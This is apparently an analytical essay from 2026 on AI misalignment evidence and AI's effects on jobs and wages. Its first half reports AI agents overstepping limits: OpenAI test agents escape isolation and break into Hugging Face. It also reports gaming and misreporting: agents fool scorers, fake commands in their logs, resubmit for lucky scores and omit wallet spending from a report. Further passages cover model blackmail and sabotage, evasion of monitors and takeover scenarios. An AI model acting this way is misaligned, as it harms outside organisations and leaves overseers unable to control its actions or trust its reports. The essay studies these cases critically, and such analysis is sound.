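The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then measured how often it chose blackmail, research sabotage or framing somebody for a crime.

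| Extra training | Amount of text | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

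The last row is the most encouraging because the model learned from conversations in which a person faced the dilemma, and it behaved better when it faced one itself. That looks more like a change in the learned goal than a memorised answer. In a separate experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

Training on near copies of the test was less reliable, because it reduced misconduct on the test but not on other measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have it. A good score on a known test may therefore hide a fault, as the email filter's perfect score did.

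No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. But the Claude judges that gave false labels are also recent models, so other faults remained after the blackmail stopped. Teaching a model to reason from its values might also make it more likely to put them ahead of an instruction. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits could not rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action on its own.

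### Agents that repair other models

AI systems can now do some of the work of fixing faults in AI models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, invented training methods and tested them on small open models, spending about half an hour on each attempt.

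The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour each method closed. If a model behaved well 60 per cent of the time before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the method had closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean over several tests, which multiplies the results together and takes a root. A method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. It was therefore hard for the agents to succeed by fixing one test and neglecting the rest.

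The best-scoring methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen. However, in two comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

The agents' best methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced human researchers. But the humans had at most eight hours and no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison.

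In a smaller trial closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training examples for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This is a promising sign that today's models can help keep their successors safe.

People had already identified all ten faults and built tests for them, which is much of the work. An agent can't improve its score on a fault that has no test, so rare or unknown faults remain a problem. The study also didn't test whether the improvements would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

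### Cheating at chess and at research

AlphaZero could make only legal moves, but agents that play chess through a computer's files have more options. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which some of these agents altered the board in their favour. They did this more often when researchers told them that they couldn't win by normal play. The agents may have taken this as a hint that cheating was allowed, so it is again hard to tell whether they were following the instruction or a learned goal.

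The agents in the repair study sometimes cheated too, although they had explicit rules and a useful job. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery". In eight attempts, an agent misled the program that reviewed the agents' proposals. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from the cheating attempts.

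People can manage a cheating rate of 2.4 per cent while they check every result. The rate would matter more in a laboratory that ran thousands of such attempts and checked only the best results, because cheating makes an attempt more likely to be among them. The training that stopped Claude's blackmail is not designed to prevent cheating of this kind, and Kutasov and colleagues do not expect it to stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

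### Whether it matters if a machine has a will

None of these experiments shows that a model has a will in the sense of conscious choice, so Domingos may well be right about that. But researchers can identify a learned goal without settling the question. Langosco and colleagues do it by comparing two explanations of an agent's path through a level. Either the agent was pursuing some goal, or it was a mere device following arbitrary rules. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

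Σ *p*(path | *R*) × η(*R*),

where the sum covers every goal *R* the agent might have, and η(*R*) is how likely that goal seemed beforehand. If this is higher than the probability under the second explanation, and the agent is also scoring badly, then it is probably pursuing the wrong goal.

Suppose an agent moves right ten times in a row. If it chose left or right by coin toss, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. If it had the goal of going right and followed it nine times in ten, the chance would be about 35 per cent. Even if "go right" was only one of ten equally likely goals and none of the others fits the path, a goal explains the path about 36 times as well as a coin toss does. The calculation would be the same whether or not the agent was conscious.

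How hard a goal is to change matters more for people's safety. Resistance to shutdown mostly disappeared when researchers wrote a clearer instruction, and the fault in CoinRun shrank with slightly more varied training. But the judges still gave some false labels after they were allowed to decline. None of these systems has been shown to be able to keep a goal while people who know about the problem retrain the system.

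Training can also teach a system to stop when asked. Thorstad mentions that his dog will drop something disgusting from its mouth if he tells it to. The dog still wants to eat it, but it wants to obey more. A model could likewise prefer to finish its work and still stop on request.

Such a request has to come from somebody who knows something is wrong. In the fullest example Lynch and colleagues describe, Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed its sabotage only after the fictional project leader asked directly whether the experiment had run as approved.

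## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents

Most laboratory tests of a model's goals are set in fictional companies. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share and download AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack it, and OpenAI took more than a week to discover the attack.

The two fullest accounts, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research wrote the METR report. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote in their reasoning, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI chose the period and could remove confidential details from the METR report.

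### What OpenAI had asked the agents to do

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each one received a program with a known weakness and had to break in through that weakness, then retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions prohibited every other route. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

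Many of the tasks were probably impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have not been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a public version. Persistence helps an agent with hard tasks, but if a task is impossible, the only routes left to try are ones its instructions forbid.

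### How isolated agents formed a crowd

The agents began cooperating in May, during training. On 12 May, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in a shared store of software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through the store, and a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

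On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' heavy use of the store crashed it. OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator powers over the store, so it built a new one and tightened the rules. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for handling such incidents understood how much the agents were cooperating.

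Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help in the new store. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. The next morning, an agent with the same task but a much larger computing budget took over the first agent's notes and began handing out work. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received assignments from this second agent, directly or through others.

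On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face that people had left exposed online. The next day, agents found a way into the company's servers, and hundreds dropped other projects to join. They obtained more credentials, private data and four private collections of code. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

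OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, then at most 6 per cent used the message board and 3.5 per cent joined the attack. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined. The low overall share is not very reassuring, because most agents never used the board.

### Who noticed, and how it ended

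The attack weakened greatly before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July, many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken in.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about agents that had broken into OpenAI's systems. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. They then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so while dealing with its intruder, which was how OpenAI learned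 that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI announced this on 21 July. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's report describes them as looking for solutions online, but they had little need to steal a flag, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way.

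The agents had broken into Hugging Face to get around such a check, but OpenAI was not using one. An agent could have submitted the flag it had calculated and passed.

METR sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had more than one.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
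| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The second row shows that OpenAI's account has some basis, but METR estimated that the scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent of these agents, and that solutions or records were the main motive for about 30 per cent. These figures are rough. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to sort it. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they didn't have time to check its sorting closely.

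### A human goal pursued by unwanted means

The attack can be read as a larger version of Domingos's car that takes its passenger too literally. OpenAI gave the agents a test to pass, and they tried to pass it in ways that nobody wanted. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). When agents tampered with the records of their runs, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and they very rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. The agent that had delegated much of the work seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after the search found no link to the test, though METR notes that it may have run out of budget.

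The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on their instructions. OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions it gives its programming customers. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. Clearer instructions had a similar effect in the shutdown experiments.

The comparison with the car is imperfect because the car does exactly what its passenger says. These agents pursued the score much more faithfully than they followed instructions. They disobeyed explicit instructions, and many knew it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

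OpenAI's training records suggest why. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to copy it, and training rewarded the agent. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model. This looks like the gap between instruction and learned goal that made the earlier system run past the coin, now in a far more capable one. Domingos's remedy of adding constraints would not have been enough, since the agents already had a constraint, broke it, and looked for ways to hide that.

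### A group with purposes of its own

Under the second species argument, machines would have goals that conflict with ours, and the best evidence for this is what these agents did for one another. To learn how the scorer worked, an agent had to run an experiment that might ruin its own chance of passing. Agents volunteered even though they usually couldn't use the result themselves, because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer. One got permission only on the condition that it accept "permadeath". Another wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided to keep its promise because the result would be valuable to many others.

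METR saw no agents benefiting from the others' work without contributing. The agents also developed rules, such as orders to wait, vetoes, and digital signatures to prove who had sent a message. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, another vetoed the idea as unethical, and the first obeyed. The agent that vetoed the idea was apparently the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

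At least one agent refused to join because the attack was malicious, but no agent told a human about it. METR's search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, and others posted their concerns on the message board when they should have taken them to people.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), writing that the incident "feels like it’s more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and disable the systems meant to catch them, while the company handed over more and more of its work.

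Her percentage is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure how close a takeover is. But OpenAI's report contains early signs of two of her steps. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator privileges. Agents also obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, though OpenAI doesn't report that they used them to disable the tool.

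Much of the apparent loyalty has simpler explanations. Many volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had seen a calculated flag and expected the scorer to fail them for it. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to unofficial channels. And because the agents were all taking the same test, a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. A commenter on Cotra's essay suggested that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description for a system that is trying very hard to complete its task.

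That reader may be right about the motive, but the argument from instrumental goals doesn't require a different one. Agents that were only trying to pass a test collected credentials, servers and helpers because these might be useful. The attack is good evidence that agents will seek power, at least when a task is impossible and the usual safeguards are off. It is much weaker evidence that they will seek enough power to disempower humanity, because METR found no shared aim beyond the test.

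### Other unauthorised actions in 2026

Other AI companies have the same problem as OpenAI. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that it had configured wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

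To measure how often agents behave this way, researchers have to repeat the same test many times rather than count incidents. The UK AI Security Institute did this with an early version of GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute used a full simulation, so no outsider was harmed. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower, but the increase from one model to the next is worrying.

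By the start of October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Two weeks later, it disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

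*OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a much smaller case that may be just as instructive. An OpenAI research agent spent cryptocurrency from a test wallet without permission and left the spending out of its report. The sums in a test wallet hardly matter, but a manager who relied on that report would have had no reason to investigate.

### Whether people can still stop such systems

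OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point in June and July by ending the tests, but its staff misjudged when to do so. On 27 June, they knew about the message board and chose not to end the tests. They then tried to fix the store while letting the tests resume, and agents were back on the internet about two days after the rebuild. On 19 July, staff acted within hours.

OpenAI has since started automatically monitoring its agents' written reasoning, and says this would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. They put much more effort into falsifying the record of their actions than into hiding their reasoning. About 7 per cent of the records METR studied contained at least one faked command, where an agent appeared to run one command while running another. METR found only small,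 obvious trials of the technique, but warned that it might have missed subtler ones. Monitoring will become less useful if later models learn to disguise their reasoning as well.

OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if staff don't respond quickly to an alert. This would help when nobody answers an alert, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when staff answered the alert and misjudged it.

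The company also paused some of its work. In August, it suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, another agent escaped during training. Five days later, OpenAI announced a pause in training and testing its most advanced models. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, claims this pause lasted only five days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). Five days might be enough to close a known security gap, but it is very little time to change what a model has learned to do.

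OpenAI made a more costly decision at the end of September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). This is evidence that people can still refuse to release a system they don't trust, even under commercial pressure. However, OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the July attack, so cancelling a release would not have prevented the attack.

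Outsiders can do little to stop such systems if they don't hear about the incidents. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times and made only 27 of the cases public. No court has tested these figures. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had added safeguards and published technical reports, and criticised the state for singling it out over risks that the whole industry faces, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. The whole industry may well face these risks, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI would have kept most of its cases private.

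METR praised OpenAI for giving its investigators access and sharing so much data. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* was less impressed, and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates transport accidents, by law if necessary. OpenAI has since begun a pilot programme giving four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo, which will look for signs of sabotage, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold some material. The choice of models will matter a great deal, because only a few OpenAI staff had been using the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

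## Jobs and wages when machines can do mental work

Machines can displace people even while doing exactly what their owners want, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which broke their instructions. Ernest Davis raised this objection to the master algorithm. Domingos answers that when machines took over farming, the people who used to farm found other work. The comparison is a good one for machines that can do only some of what people do, but economists disagree about whether it would hold for machines that could do nearly all of it.

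### Farm workers and horses

About 40 per cent of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, and about 2 per cent did in 2000. With tractors, fertiliser and better seed, the smaller workforce in 2000 grew far more food than farm workers had in 1900.

Other work was available partly because people can eat only so much. As food got cheaper, families spent the savings on cars, cinema tickets and medical care, and businesses hired people to supply them. Farm children could take those jobs because more of them stayed at school. Fewer than one in ten young Americans finished high school in 1910, but about half did by 1940. Most importantly, tractors could pull a plough better than any team of men but couldn't do the new jobs, such as keeping accounts or nursing patients.

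The change was also slow. Farming's share of the workforce shrank by about 3 per cent a year on average, and the number of farm workers fell even more slowly because the whole workforce was growing. If people work for 45 years, retirement alone removes about 2.2 per cent of a workforce each year, so farming could shrink largely because farmers' children chose other work. But after the Second World War, mechanical cotton pickers pushed out southern sharecroppers within a few decades. Many were Black families who left for cities where employers discriminated against them.

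In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief expected people to lose their importance in production, as horses had when tractors replaced them. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Most of the animals had no other work to do, because farmers used them almost entirely for power, which engines supplied more cheaply.

When a machine takes over a task, people spend the savings on other things, and which comparison fits depends on who does the work of providing them. In the twentieth century, that work needed skills no machine had. A general learner might pick up the new work within months, before many people had retrained for it. The farming comparison therefore holds only if there is a lasting supply of work that machines can't do, or can do only at a higher cost than a person needs to live on. Unlike horses, people have some protection because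 they can own machines and vote.

### A wage for someone worse at everything

A person can be worse than a machine at every task and still be employable. Suppose a firm sells product descriptions to online shops for $1 each and also has to answer its customers' queries. Its one machine can write 100 descriptions or answer 20 queries an hour. Maya can write 2 descriptions or answer 4 queries an hour, so the machine is 50 times as fast as she is at writing descriptions and five times as fast at answering queries.

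The machine is busy all day and the firm can't get another. If Maya spends an hour on queries, she answers 4 and saves the machine 12 minutes. In that time the machine can write 20 more descriptions, worth $20, so the firm would gain by paying her less than $20 an hour. If she wrote descriptions instead, she would add only $2 in that hour.

Economists call this comparative advantage. Maya gives up half a description for each query she answers, while the machine gives up five descriptions, so her time is better spent on queries. The principle goes back to David Ricardo, who used it in 1817 to explain why a country that is worse at making everything can still gain from trade.

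Maya's wage, however, depends on the machine being scarce. Once the firm can rent as much machine time as it likes, it will never pay her more for an hour of queries than the cost of the 12 minutes of machine time that could replace her. Competition between firms also pushes the price of a description down to the cost of the machine time.

| Rent for an hour of machine time | Price of a description | Most the firm would pay Maya for an hour | Hours she must work to pay $800 for a room |
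|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1.00 | $20 | 40 |
| $20 | $0.20 | $4 | 200 |
| $5 | $0.05 | $1 | 800 |

Maya still has a comparative advantage in the last row, but she would have to work more than the 720 hours in a 30-day month to earn enough to survive. Her comparative advantage is in the task that suits her best, but that doesn't guarantee the task will pay enough to live on.

An hour's pay still buys her 20 descriptions in every row of the table, because the price of descriptions has fallen as fast as her wage. If machines made everything she needed, the fall in her wage wouldn't matter. But the room stays expensive because nobody can make more land in the middle of a city.

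### Restrepo's economy after general AI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that computers can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He includes therapy, and asks whether you would really insist on a human therapist if a system as skilled as the world's best were available at any hour.

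Restrepo calls work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science, bottleneck work. He calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it, as with crafts or live performance. Some supplementary work may stay with people, but machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people.

If only people did some bottleneck task, the number of people would limit how much of it got done while everything else expanded. Eventually, an extra unit of computing power would be worth more on that task than anywhere else. It would then make sense to use machines for it, even though Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage might seem to imply that people and machines would each specialise.

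In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, the economy's output becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the supply of computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to do everything people do, and *A* is what one unit of computing power produces. People's work is worth *A* × *H* altogether. If *H* is 100 and *Q* is also 100, labour earns half of all income. When *Q* reaches 900, labour earns a tenth, and at 9,900 it earns a hundredth. Total wages are the same in all three cases.

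The cost of automation also limits wages for work that people still do. If singers earned more than it would cost to replace them with computers, somebody would replace them.

Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages would be higher than before general AI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, they would work outside that zone only if they earned at least as much as they could inside it. This argument is good as long as computing power and human skill are the only scarce things. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if the zone has to compete with AI companies for land or other limited resources, though he thinks wages and rents together would still rise. That would not help Maya much, since she pays rent and doesn't collect it. The result also applies only to total wages, so some workers could lose while others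 gain.

Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect Restrepo's model to an older question about whether a superintelligence would trade with people, given that people don't trade with ants. The hopeful answer is that it would, because even a superintelligence has limited time. The model supports that answer, but the trade may be worth very little compared with everything else the machines produce.

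It could also take a long time to get there. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, 8 billion brains can perform about 80,000 times as many operations as all the computers, so computing power would have to double about 16 times to catch up. This is only a rough guide, because a machine may be able to do a job with far fewer operations than a person's brain uses, as a pocket calculator does with arithmetic.

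How automation affects current workers depends on what limits it. If the limit is computing power, machine time gets cheaper gradually and workers have time to move between tasks. If computing power is plentiful and only the method is missing, firms can automate a task as soon as someone finds the method. Pay for the last tasks left to workers with a given skill then drops suddenly, while people whose work machines still can't do may earn a large premium for a while.

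### Work that is expensive to check

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) agree that pay will fall towards the cost of computing, but only for work that people can measure. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computers and methods improve, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. They therefore expect pay to shift towards people who can check results or who will take responsibility when something goes wrong.

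The danger comes from work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm may still profit from using the machine, because it keeps the savings while its customers or the public bear much of the harm from hidden mistakes. Catalini and colleagues expect measured output in such an economy to be high but worth much less than it appears. They also warn that using AI to check AI can give false confidence.

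People normally learn to check work by doing it first. A junior lawyer reads hundreds of dull contracts and learns to notice the unusual ones. If firms automate the dull contracts, they save money now but have fewer experienced lawyers in 15 years. The senior lawyers may also be writing down what they know to train the systems that will replace them. Each firm also has a reason to let others train juniors, because juniors can take their skills to a competitor.

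This is a theory, and its forecast that AI will transform the world economy within 12 to 24 months of February 2026 seems much too confident. But it offers a reason why young people might lose out first.

### A 19 per cent gap among young workers

The best-known evidence comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do, then compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, with employment in June 2026.

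Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the other three groups, so it doesn't measure job losses alone. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2 per cent.

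Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Base pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mainly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or growing, which fits the distinction between displacement and augmentation.

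Brynjolfsson and colleagues emphasise that the comparison doesn't show that AI caused the gap. The most exposed jobs also tend to need a degree. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. The narrower gap could mean that something else was hurting graduates, or that AI hurts them because it is good at what universities teach. For 2022 to 2024, government survey data showed a gap of only about 2 points, which could have been due to chance, while the payroll data showed a gap of 13 points.

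### Whether remote work is to blame

Remote work is the main rival explanation. A new graduate who works from home is harder to supervise and learns less from colleagues, so employers may prefer someone with experience. The jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can help with, so the two causes are hard to tell apart.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tried to separate the effect of AI from that of remote work, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they examined each factor separately, a large difference in either AI exposure or suitability for remote work predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was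 often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

The Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began to decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. New York Fed economists also found that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

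When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with a control for remote work, the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. Young people also lost ground in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. And the gap kept growing long after the sudden move to remote work, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, so they provide little evidence about the more capable agents that firms have adopted since.

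Both explanations may be partly right. Deming suggests that remote work prepared the way for AI by turning office jobs into separate digital tasks. A manager who already sends instructions and receives finished documents online can more easily replace the worker with AI.

The wider figures are weak evidence either way. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) gives an unemployment rate of 5.6 per cent for recent American graduates in the second quarter of 2026, and reports that 42 per cent of graduates were in jobs that don't normally need a degree. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment had also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. National studies in Denmark and the United States have found no clear link between AI and total employment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).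 AI has probably reduced hiring for some entry-level jobs, but nobody can yet say how much of the 19 per cent it explains.

### Twice as many changes to the code

If AI made workers far more productive, firms might need fewer of them, or might lower their prices and sell more. Software is the best place to look for these productivity gains because programmers adopted AI early.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The chief measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The company gave its staff unlimited use of AI tools, so the results are probably near the upper end of what firms can expect.

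The average developer at one company went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Some of that rise might have happened without AI. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same month, and estimated that AI raised output by about 46 per cent. The typical change also got larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gains were mostly in newer programs. Output rose by about 12 per cent in programs the company had started before 2022, and that rise could be due to chance.

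Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check. Humans reviewed 68 per cent of changes, down from 89, and left written comments on 21 per cent, down from 39, while automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The company didn't have to undo changes more often, so quality didn't suddenly collapse, but that measure would miss a security hole nobody had found yet. The company mostly chose speed over checking, a trade-off that Domingos left out.

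More code does not necessarily mean more software that people want, because code is only one part of what goes into a product. At this company, new features and bug fixes grew faster than changes overall, which suggests the increase included real work, but He and colleagues had no measure of what the added code was worth.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a long delay between gains like these and any large effect on the economy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, but over decades. "Normal" means that AI will spread the way earlier technologies did. Narayanan complains that people who hear only the title assume he thinks AI is trivial.

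In the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on*, Narayanan divided the process into four stages. Researchers improve the models. Companies turn them into products, such as coding agents. Early users learn what the products are good for. Finally, organisations change their structure, training and rules to make full use of them. This last stage is the slowest, and he thinks it has hardly begun even in software.

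Narayanan speculates that once agents can build large, reliable programs, each team might have its own custom software, and separate software companies might disappear. A better model alone would not bring this about, because customers would also have to stop buying standard products, hire different people and decide who is responsible when the software fails. He therefore doubts that firms will gain much by simply replacing a human worker with an AI agent, just as factories gained little from only replacing their engines.

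If AI amplifies what people can do, he argues, the next few years are better spent developing judgement and skills that complement it. Someone who expects AI to replace everybody within those years might instead try to get rich first, as some people in Silicon Valley are doing.

The evidence so far gives his case some support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that nearly half of American workers have adopted AI, but a Danish study cited by Lambert and Schindler found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared. Developers gained more the longer they used AI tools, and even the company with unlimited access took ten months to double its pull requests, though that is still quick compared with the time electric motors took to raise productivity.

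The strongest reply is that we can infer from a slow start when the change will come, but not what it will be like. Electricity also spread slowly, but it left people with plenty to do because it couldn't think. If a machine could eventually do nearly all mental work more cheaply than people, the limit on wages would apply whether that took four years or 40. Narayanan and Kapoor must therefore also claim that people will keep finding work that machines can't do as cheaply. They expect much of this work to be directing and supervising AI. Catalini and colleagues give a reason to think such work will be valuable, but the company that doubled its pull requests shows how readily an employer may do less of it.

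AI may also speed up the slow stage, in which firms reorganise around the new technology. Agents can help rewrite a firm's procedures, whereas electric motors couldn't help redesign a factory. Agents can also use the email and websites that people already use. New firms can start with agents and take customers from old firms that never reorganise. Based on Deming's argument, remote work may already have led to some of this reorganisation.

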